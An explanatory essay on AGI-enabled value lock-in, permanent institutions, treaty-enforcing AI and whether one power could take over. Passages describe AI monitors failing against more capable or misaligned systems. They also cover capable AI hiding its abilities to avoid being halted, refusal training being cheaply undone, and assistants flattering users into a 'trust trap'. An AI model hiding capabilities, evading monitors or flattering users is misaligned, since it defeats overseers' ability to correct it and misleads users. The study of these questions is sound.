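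*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the AI chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run, based on projected shipments of the memory those chips need. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports the result as 33 to 171 million at once with the most capable models. With cheap models, the upper bound is nearly 2 billion, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Watching 8 billion people with one agent each, using the best models, would take about 50 to 240 times as much capacity. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would grow 50-fold in about two and a half years.

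Epoch AI also found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a 300-fold fall would take a little over two years instead of ten. Epoch tested performance on mathematics, science and games, so the trend may not hold for judging whether someone is plotting a revolt. Even so, cost looks like a much smaller obstacle to mass surveillance than it did in 2022.

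Watching other AI systems might be harder than watching people. If a disloyal system were much more capable than its watcher, the watcher might not understand what the system was doing. To avoid this, the institution might have to use the most advanced AI itself, or ban any AI more capable than its own.

### How much control it would need

Finnveden and colleagues think far less surveillance would probably be enough, though they are less sure of this than of the extreme case. The institution would mainly have to stop others from acquiring weapons that could destroy it, building a rival power, or leaving for space it did not control. Any civilisation that wanted to survive might have to control the most destructive weapons anyway. If the institution had already claimed all the space within reach, it would not need to guard against people leaving.

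The institution would probably not have to control what people thought, because they could not threaten it no matter what they believed. There are two possible exceptions. Some arguments might disturb the institution's own AI systems, as discussed in the previous section. The institution might also rely on an old AI design because that design had more stable goals, and then have to stop anyone from inventing a better one.

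An institution could resist every attempt to overthrow it by force and still let people vote to change its policies or even the system itself.

Finnveden and colleagues' main doubt about this part of the argument is cybersecurity. A hack that would do limited damage in a divided world might cause trouble everywhere in a world with one centre of power. This is a serious problem because it weakens the institution's main defence against accidents. Copies at a thousand sites are good protection against an earthquake, but if they all run the same software, one flaw could let an attacker into all of them. The institution could use several different designs, but it would then have to make sure each one was loyal.

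### Stability in stages

An institution could develop the ability to last a million years gradually. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could first secure a few decades of stability, and use that time to develop better technology and extend its expected life to a few hundred years. Some of the early work, such as setting up a central body to enforce international agreements, would not have to be repeated. Further stability might then take few resources, although they accept that other demands on resources could rise.

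In his Forethought essay, MacAskill calls a similar idea "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the leaders of a world government can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20 in power, and those 20 to secure another 40. After 17 doublings, the period they secure is more than 1.3 million years.

The chance of getting that far depends on how the risk of failure changes from one doubling to the next. If the risk is 5 per cent at each of the 17 doublings, the chance of success is 0.95^17, or about 42 per cent. If the risk starts at 5 per cent and halves each time, the chance of success is about 90 per cent, and adding more doublings barely changes it.

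Even the less favourable case is quite optimistic. Each period is twice as long as the one before, so a constant 5 per cent risk per period means that the annual risk must halve from one period to the next. Better technology and more loyal staff could reduce the risk early on, but it is less clear what would keep reducing it after a hundred thousand years. The argument is strongest if the institution eventually stops facing new dangers.

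MacAskill concludes that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent lock-in. He thinks the American Founding Fathers may already have locked in some of their values. Those values have survived in a recognisable form for about 250 years and might become permanent if the United States won the race to superintelligence and built AI-run institutions based on them.

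### Whether one power could take over

Robin Hanson doubts that any power would reach this position. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that immortality alone would not let anyone take over the world, since it is easy to imagine many immortal beings competing with each other. He thinks only "foom", in which a single AI very suddenly becomes far more capable than everyone else combined, might lead to a takeover, and he considers it unlikely.

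"AGI and Lock-in" does not predict that one group will seize the world, though this would be a good objection if it did. Its third claim relies on an agreement among most of the world's powers, which does not require a sudden leap but may be just as unlikely. Hanson himself warns that central powers strong enough to limit competition between nations could use their dominance to keep values stable. He therefore seems to accept that such powers could cause lock-in, and wants people not to create them.

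MacAskill is less sceptical about a takeover. He expects AI to speed up its own development so much that a small lead could soon become decisive. He thinks it reasonably likely that a single dominant country, alliance or world government will emerge in the decades after AGI. His argument relies on very rapid progress, so it is unlikely to persuade someone who shares Hanson's doubts.

Hanson's other objection is that even a power that kept control of Earth would meet alien rivals in about a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues also expect the first sighting of another civilisation to be billions of years away, and admit that aliens might be stronger. Such rivals are a serious problem for the claim about trillions of years, but do not affect the claim about millions. The outcome would depend on whether anyone could successfully attack territory that another civilisation already held.

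An institution that survived such encounters might eventually be safe from new ones. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will probably make it impossible to travel beyond a few dozen nearby galaxies. An institution that controlled all of those galaxies would never face outside interference again.

### A world without a dominant power

MacAskill's other route to permanence is a world that nobody rules, where defence stays much easier than attack. Weak states could then hold their territory against strong ones, so whoever held territory at the start could keep it for ever. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage in the past, but attackers eventually found ways to overcome them. The advantage would last only if defence was still easier once there was nothing important left to invent.

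MacAskill thinks this could happen with star systems. If they were easy to defend, a great deal would depend on how people first divided them. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when space settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Even with secure borders, each group would still need some way to stop its own values from changing.

If territory were not secure, competition might decide which values survived. The economist Chassang (2026) studied this in *Interactive Alignment*, using a game in which AI agents run farms. Half grow barley and half grow hops, so they have to trade to make beer. Each agent follows a short written constitution, which its trading partner can read before deciding whether to trade. Each agent then chooses how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Some farms die each round, and the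 agents that invest most are the most likely to get the new farms that replace them, so giving beer to humans puts an agent at a disadvantage.

Agents can resist the spread of selfish agents by refusing to trade with them, but Chassang proved that a simple version of this rule is not stable. If nobody checks whether an agent enforces the rule, the agent loses nothing by stopping, and selfish agents can then spread. A stricter rule also rejects partners who are willing to trade with selfish agents. In a very large population, the stricter rule defeats a few selfish newcomers, because they can trade only with each other.

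The strict rule fails in a smaller population where agents keep changing at random. Eventually enough of them become selfish for selfishness to take over, and the reverse change is much harder. When such random changes are very rare, the long-run share of strict agents is about (1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of agents and *s* is the fraction of beer that they give away. If 11 agents each give away half, the share is about 0.1 per cent.

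Chassang found a better result for "pragmatic" agents, which share and enforce the rule only when they are a large enough majority. Under certain conditions, a population that can switch between pragmatic and selfish agents spends at least half its time in the fully pragmatic state, which is a great improvement but still far short of lock-in.

He then ran the game with 100 farms controlled by a language model. Each run lasted 100 rounds, with 40 farms replaced in each round, and he did ten runs for every starting constitution. The agents revised their constitutions after each round, with a 25 per cent chance that one principle would be rewritten from scratch.

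| Starting principles | Share of beer given to humans | Total given to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Give at least half to humans | 14% | 2,371 |
| Also refuse partners who do not commit to sharing | 22% | 3,412 |
| Also refuse partners who are not selective | 27% | 3,472 |
| Pragmatic version of these rules | 33% | 4,334 |

The strict rule raised the share but barely changed the total, because the agents rejected so many trades that they made less beer. The pragmatic version did best on both measures. Sharing still declined under all four constitutions, and in the last 20 rounds it averaged about 6 per cent under the first three.

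These results suggest that good initial values may not survive in a competitive world if they slow growth, even when agents try to enforce them. Competition could also produce a kind of lock-in that nobody chose, since Chassang proved that a wholly selfish population can resist a small number of generous newcomers.

The game is much less informative about the kind of institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe. Its agents constantly rewrite their principles, and none can restore an earlier version of itself. Chassang chose high rates of death and change to speed up the process. The enforcement method also works only if agents can see each other's principles and production does not become concentrated among a few of them.

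Most importantly, no farm in the game is secure. In MacAskill's world of easily defended star systems, a generous group could grow more slowly than its neighbours and still keep everything it had. Without a dominant institution, the survival of values that slow a group's growth may therefore depend less on how well their supporters enforce them than on whether growing slowly puts the group's territory at risk.

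## The dangers of lock-in and its use in global governance

### Why people might want permanence

People who expect competition to erode their values have a reason to make those values permanent. Some rulers have wanted permanence for worse reasons. The Forethought edition of *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of the pharaoh Akhenaten, who tried to end the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, the sun disc. He had some of the other gods' names erased and put up monuments with names meaning that they would last forever. After he died, traditional religion gradually returned and people pulled down many of the monuments. With the means to enforce stability, he might have prevented this.

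People who oppose tyranny might also want to make some institutions or values permanent. Libertarians might want permanent limits on interference with individual freedom. People who are unsure what the future should look like might want to guarantee that later generations can decide under good conditions. Many groups would also agree that nobody should ever use a weapon that could end civilisation.

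Fear of rival values is another motive for lock-in. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill describes several purges, including one in which Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people. He argues that anyone with strong values might think it reckless not to entrench them, since a liberal would worry about a later fascist government and a fascist about a later liberal one. Because every side can reason this way, each side's attempt to protect itself gives the others more to fear.

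Maintaining stability takes resources, but a society with AGI could be extremely rich. Most people gain less from each further increase in their wealth, so they might willingly spend wealth on stability once everyone on Earth was living well. Other people would keep valuing extra resources just as much, for example because they want as many happy beings as possible to exist. They would care mainly about how civilisation used the resources of space. If they also cared as much about distant centuries as about their own, stability would be essential to them.

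Leaders may also need stability to stay safe and in office. AI systems could think much faster than people, which could speed up wars and shifts of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine twentieth-century history running ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that leaders who wanted to keep their power for one ordinary lifetime might have to make society much more stable than it would otherwise be. Longer lifespans would give leaders even more reason to do so.

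Neither these motives nor the argument from a fixed yearly chance of entering a permanent state shows how likely lock-in is. The argument assumes that the yearly chance does not shrink and that at least one such state has no way out. It also leaves open when society would enter one and which features would become fixed.

MacAskill does estimate that the variance of the future's value will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely possible outcomes differ, and this fall is equivalent to a drop of about 18 per cent in the standard deviation, a more familiar measure of spread. On this estimate, most of the uncertainty about how good the future will be would remain in 2100. The figure shows how seriously MacAskill takes lock-in, but it is weak evidence of how likely lock-in is, because he presents it as his own view and does not derive it.

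### How mistakes could become permanent

Values can be bad because they include something cruel, or because they leave out something valuable and are too inflexible for anyone to add it later. Well-meaning founders could easily make the second mistake, since few people in any past century could have written a moral code that their descendants would fully accept.

MacAskill thinks a global dictator would probably do more harm than an average person with the same power. People who seek absolute power are more likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. A dictator also never has to defend a moral view to someone who disagrees with it.

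A locked-in dictatorship might look peaceful, because its subjects could sincerely approve of it. MacAskill expects most beings after AGI to be AI systems, whose makers will choose their preferences. Technology may eventually let people choose their biological children's preferences too. A dictator could then fill the world with loyal subjects, and would not need to watch or repress them if they were certain never to rebel.

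A dictator could hardly be certain that subjects designed to support the regime would keep supporting it, because their goals can drift just as officials' goals can. A cautious dictator would probably keep some surveillance. Even if the design worked perfectly, the subjects' approval would be poor evidence that the regime was good. Consent normally counts in a government's favour, but much less so if the government chose what its subjects would consent to.

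Free societies could lock in their values in a similar way without meaning to. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. If parents could ensure that their children shared their moral views, new generations would no longer correct the mistakes of old ones. Adults might also alter themselves: a believer could remove their own ability to doubt, and social pressure could lead ordinary people to make themselves permanently unable to accept views their community finds abhorrent.

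The AI systems that keep an institution stable might matter morally. Finnveden and colleagues accept that some methods for preventing drift, such as frequent resets and certain tests, would be seriously unethical if used on human minds. They suggest that engineers might be able to design AI minds that such treatment would not harm. They also point out that unscrupulous people could use the methods even if doing so were unethical, so the danger of lock-in would remain.

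AI companies may have an interest in not settling whether AI systems have morally relevant feelings. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect developers to face pressure to train AI systems to prefer servitude, or to deny having such feelings whether or not they do. The founders of a permanent institution could mistake the results of this training for evidence that their AI systems were content, and the institution might then mistreat those systems for as long as it lasted.

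### Lock-in without a ruler

Values might also become harder to change because of ordinary, helpful products. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. The authors, who work at Google DeepMind, represent values as points in a space. *V* is the user's values, *M* is the assistant's picture of them, and *E* is the values that would work best in current conditions. The user learns from experience at a rate *w*, while the assistant pulls the user back towards its picture with a strength α. The assistant updates this picture at a rate λ:

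d*V*/d*t* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

d*M*/d*t* = λ(*V* − *M*)

If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, the user's values eventually lag behind them by *v*(α + λ)/(λ*w*). Without the assistant, the lag would be *v*/*w*, so the assistant multiplies it by 1 + α/λ. In the model's standard settings, α and λ are both 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. With α at 0.5 instead, the assistant makes the lag six times as large.

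Users in the model rely more on an assistant the better it matches their values, even if those values no longer suit the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it keeps users from noticing that the assistant's picture of them is out of date.

In one simulation, conditions changed suddenly. A population with α at 0.1 was poorly matched to the new conditions at first but soon recovered, while one with α at 0.5 stayed poorly matched.

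The delay grows if institutions follow public opinion. Suppose institutions adjust to the public as quickly as people learn from conditions. Even without assistants, society in the model would then change at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. If α equals λ, the speed falls to a third, and if α is five times λ, it falls to a seventh. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation".

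This is a weaker kind of lock-in than "AGI and Lock-in" describes. In the model, the assistants slow change but never stop it, and a user always catches up eventually if conditions stop changing. The model also assumes that people do better when their values fit prevailing conditions, though the paper that presents it acknowledges that resisting those conditions can be morally necessary.

One proposed remedy is for assistants to influence a user less when the user's values fall behind, and to update their picture of the user faster. But someone would have to decide which values count as up to date, which could give the assistants' makers great influence over how society changes.

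### Agreements that bind their makers

AGI could make a dictatorship permanent, but it could also help rivals trust each other. Agreements often fail because neither side can guarantee its own future behavior. For example, a country that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it can demand better ones. The political scientist James Fearon listed this commitment problem as one of three reasons rational parties might fight.

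Suppose two rival countries want a permanent ban on engineered viruses as weapons. Each fears that a future government on the other side will break the ban in secret. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that such rivals could jointly design AI systems whose goal is to uphold the compromise, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. A later government could not then escape the ban just by changing its mind.

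MacAskill describes four steps by which a dominant power could make a constitution permanent. A world government could use them for the virus ban.

1. Developers align an AGI so that it understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. For the ban, the AGI would have to learn what the negotiators meant by a weapon, including how to treat vaccine research that uses the same techniques.
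2. The government gives the AGI the power to enforce the constitution. The AGI could run the country itself. Alternatively, all military and police AI could obey the constitution, consult the AGI when its meaning was unclear, and stop anyone from building disloyal forces.
3. Engineers store copies of the AGI in several places.
4. The government reloads the original AGI to check that the systems enforcing the constitution have kept their goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution.

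Madison's ghost could explain what the framers meant, but the comparison also shows a weakness. Madison owned slaves, so his view of the text would have been little help to anyone trying to abolish slavery.

Two countries with no common government would also need proof that all of each other's military and police AI obeyed the treaty. MacAskill thinks they could get this proof in principle, if researchers learned to understand an AGI from its internal workings.

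Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, show how hard it would be for the United States to convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A rival would need to know that the AI systems it could inspect were unable or unwilling to help with an attack, and that no powerful systems were hidden elsewhere. Inspectors might have to track much of the country's computing hardware to rule out secret data centres. Inspection results could also go out of date, because anyone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply undo some of the training that makes it refuse requests.

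MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that countries could instead rely on "treaty bots", third-party AI systems that verifiably enforce an agreement between two sides. For the virus ban, a treaty bot might inspect laboratories in both countries and shut down forbidden projects. Neither country would have to trust the other's AI, but both would have to trust the bot and give it access to some of their most secret sites.

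An AGI that enforces a treaty might not need much force. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a treaty against building superintelligence would probably need little enforcement if every state was rational and preferred that nobody build it. A state would then have no reason to cheat as long as it had some confidence that the others were not cheating. A treaty against making a virus that would kill its makers' own people might also need little enforcement, but not if one country secretly had a vaccine. Terrorists who did not care about surviving would also be a problem.

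Treaty AI might also be less adaptable than these proposals require. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* discusses several ways AI systems might bind themselves, and finds none that obviously works for a wide enough range of commitments. Some promises are easy to trust because of special circumstances, such as a sibling's promise to return an expensive camera. A method that relied on such circumstances might be no use for an arms treaty between rivals.

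### Guarantees that pass to later systems

AI systems already help develop their successors. Even if the first treaty AI were completely reliable, a later system it helped build might not be. Patell and Guest consider a guarantee that each system would refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same guarantee.

"AGI and Lock-in" predicts that guaranteeing AI systems will permanently follow a principle would be extremely difficult, since developers cannot yet make even one system reliably refuse certain requests. It would also be dangerous, because it would deliberately prevent developers from changing a system's goals if they had made a mistake. The same method could preserve a malicious principle as well as it could preserve respect for national sovereignty.

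A guarantee might also have to cover the technologies that AI systems invent. For the virus ban, this could mean refusing much useful medical research in case someone later used it to make a weapon.

Patell and Guest also suggest a more modest step: AI developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that describe how their systems should behave. This would signal good intentions but would not make an attack impossible. They add that a rival may need reassurance only until it catches up or the strategic situation otherwise changes. In such cases, a treaty lasting a few decades could prevent a war without the risks of a permanent treaty.

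### When to make the agreement

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) argues for building commitment devices early. He models humans and AI as two parties bargaining over resources. If the AI does not care about humans, humans can stay as well off as they were before AI only while they have enough leverage. Their leverage comes from supplying things the AI needs and from being able to harm its interests. Mohseni assumes both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable.

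In one version of the model, humans can halt AI development after a first period. They may do so even if continuing could benefit both sides, because the AI cannot commit to treating them well once it is stronger. If the AI could commit to a later division of resources, humans would halt only when no such division would make both sides better off than halting.

Any commitment device would have to bind an AI that might later outthink its enforcers, and its terms would reflect each side's bargaining power at the time it was made. Mohseni therefore recommends building such devices while humans can still halt the transition. But people may not know when that time is running out, because if they would halt any AI found to be highly capable, capable systems would have a reason to hide their abilities, whether or not they were aligned.

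Mohseni also argues that a binding institution moves the alignment problem to whoever enforces it. In another part of his model, AI systems spread in proportion to the resources they keep, and monitors come from the same population as the systems they watch. Suppose aligned systems leave 20 per cent of their resources to humans. Suppose also that monitors confiscate everything from the misaligned systems they catch, and would catch half of them if all monitors were aligned. Misaligned systems would then die out if they made up less than 60 per cent of the population, and take over if they made up more. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population. The virus ban would need the same precaution if AI systems enforced it.

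People would have the most leverage if they acted early, but they would also know the least about advanced AI and the world it would produce. It would make sense to secure a fair share of power then, but not to write rules that nobody could ever change.

### Leaving room for change

MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI could keep an agreement in force even if both sides came to regret it. Suppose a natural plague appeared and scientists could stop it only with research that the virus ban prohibited. Both governments might want an exception, but an AI that accepted no amendments would block it.

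Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it may be good for an institution to resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. For example, the treaty AI might accept an amendment to the virus ban only if both countries' legislatures passed it twice, several years apart. It would then have to protect the votes as carefully as the ban itself. An easier procedure would help the countries correct mistakes but give each less assurance that the ban would last. No voting procedure would help much if a government could design the voters' preferences.

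In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that people will have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the "lock-in paradox". He hopes for a "long reflection", a stable period that might last many centuries, in which people would debate what kind of society they wanted before doing anything irreversible. He also considers international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market.

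Both proposals are subject to Robin Hanson's warning that strong central powers could themselves cause lock-in. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he expects values to converge much faster under such powers than under free competition. He also doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values in the past. In his view, many people want central regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose in free competition.

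The danger Hanson describes is a serious objection to a world government that supervised a long reflection, because such a government would have to decide which changes in values were legitimate. It is a less serious objection to a virus ban between two countries, since each could keep its own forces and check the other's, and neither would need to control what anyone believed. A ban that covered every small laboratory would carry more of this danger, because it would need inspectors almost everywhere, and anyone who changed the goals of the AI directing them could use the same system to enforce almost anything else.
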